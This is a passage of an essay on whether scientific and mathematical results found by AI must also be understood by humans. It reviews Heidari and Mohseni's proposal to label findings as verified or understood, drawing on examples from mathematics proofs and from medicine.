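Many mathematicians share the first view. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) cites William Thurston, who held that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, not just on producing formal arguments. Yuen gives a more personal version in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He presumes that OpenAI's proof of one of his favourite problems is correct, but says he wouldn't want to trade the experience of working on it himself, which taught him a lot of mathematics and showed him that he could solve hard problems. This is unlikely to persuade a reader who doesn't value understanding for its own sake, and Heidari and Mohseni offer little further argument for the view.

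The stronger reason to want results to be understood is practical. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) adds that theories people can follow help them find errors, form new hypotheses by analogy and connect discoveries in different fields. He compares science without such theories to chess, where grandmasters trust an engine's moves because it wins, even when they can't explain the moves. But the rules of chess stay the same, whereas scientists often apply a theory to situations nobody has tested, and then they need to know when it stops working.

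The argument from self-determination seems to prove less than Heidari and Mohseni want. A patient can make an informed decision about a drug if she knows how likely it is to help her and what its side effects are. She can also dispute a company's claims by pointing to a badly run trial. Neither requires her, or anyone else, to know what the drug does inside a cell. People do need to understand the evidence and their choices, but that is less demanding than understanding why every finding is true.

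### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni propose that scientists record whether a finding is verified and whether it is also understood, rather than reject results that nobody understands. A finding is *verified* if someone has checked it by methods the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It is *understood* if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Scientists reporting an AI's discovery would state whether any human can explain why it holds, and anyone whose later paper relied on a finding that nobody understands would say so. Funders would pay people to explain verified findings, starting with those that would do the most harm if they were wrong or that many other findings depend on.

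Under this scheme, the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem probably moved from verified to understood when Blanc and his colleagues worked through it. Baricitinib is harder to classify, because doctors know that it helps COVID-19 patients and reduces inflammation, but not how much of the benefit comes from reducing inflammation. Heidari and Mohseni say that understanding is a matter of degree, which a label with only two values can't express. A short statement of what people can and can't explain would be more useful and only slightly longer.

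The word "verified" also covers evidence of very different strength. Lean's acceptance of a proof rules out almost any error in the formal reasoning, while replicating an experiment may only repeat a mistake in the original design. The COVID-19 networks could have passed as verified if another team had tested them on the same flawed collection of X-rays. Readers therefore need to know how a finding was verified.

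Heidari and Mohseni compare AI proofs with Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians came to accept that proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program, whereas an AI-written proof may have no strategy that any human understands. This could happen, but the two proofs of November 2026 aren't good examples of it, because experts found familiar ideas in both.

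### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The best-known argument against requiring explanations comes from medicine. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully know how lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that such cases are common in medicine, and that accurate AI systems shouldn't have to meet a standard of explanation that many accepted treatments fail.

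Delay can also lead to deaths. If a new treatment would save 10,000 people a year, waiting two years to find out why it works would let 20,000 people die. Explanations can even mislead doctors. In the 1980s many of them gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The reasoning was plausible, but nobody had adequately tested whether the treatment worked. When researchers ran a large randomised trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

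Heidari and Mohseni accept most of this. Their scheme would let doctors use a treatment as soon as trials had shown that it worked, while other researchers tried to explain it. The 20,000 deaths are therefore an objection to a stricter rule than theirs. They concede that explaining treatments that already work takes money away from finding new ones. In emergencies, they would let researchers leave even the investigation and interpretation to AI if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide on it democratically, the researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later explanation. The democratic decision could take too long in a fast-moving epidemic, unless governments had agreed on the rules beforehand.

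Lithium also shows that partial understanding can be valuable. Doctors may not know exactly how it affects mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body. They can therefore predict that dehydration, or another drug that makes the kidneys retain lithium, may raise it to a poisonous level. A trial of healthy volunteers who took no other drugs might never have revealed this. Doctors can use this knowledge to keep patients safe without a full explanation of how lithium works.

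The philosopher Ortmann goes further than London in defending reliance on AI. According to Heidari and Mohseni, he holds that scientists need only establish that an AI system is reliable, and that depending on it is no different in principle from depending on other people. Fortnow made a similar point about machine learning in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), asking whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because air travel has a strong safety record. Passengers rely on the record, but it is good partly because engineers understand planes well enough to find out why one crashed and prevent the next crash. Heidari and Mohseni similarly argue that an expert's colleagues can depend on her because someone they can question has the understanding, whereas with an opaque AI there may be no human who has it.

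### Disagreements about justification and about aims

Ortmann disagrees with Heidari and Mohseni less than it seems. Heidari and Mohseni grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they object that knowledge isn't the only aim of science. Even if both sides agreed that an AI's results were true and that everyone had good reason to believe them, they would still disagree about whether science had done its job. Their dispute is about the aims of science, so no further test of the AI could settle it.

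The argument about anaesthesia and lithium is partly about justification and partly about aims. Trials can justify the claim that a treatment works before anyone can explain how, as Heidari and Mohseni accept. How much to spend on finding the explanation depends on one's aims, so people who agree on all the evidence may still disagree about it. Tymoczko and Burge disagreed only about justification. The question Bastounis and colleagues raise, whether checking a formal proof in Lean also verifies the written proof, is also only about justification.

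Heidari and Mohseni's practical reason is that people need a way to check AI that doesn't rely wholly on AI. This is a claim about when anyone is justified in trusting AI, and it requires understanding the result only in some cases. A randomised trial or Lean's kernel can provide such a check without anyone understanding the result, though people must understand the check itself, including whom the trial included or what the formal statement means. They must also understand the result if they want to be justified in going beyond what anyone can check. For example, an engineer has to know about a bridge's steel to trust the bridge in a much colder winter.
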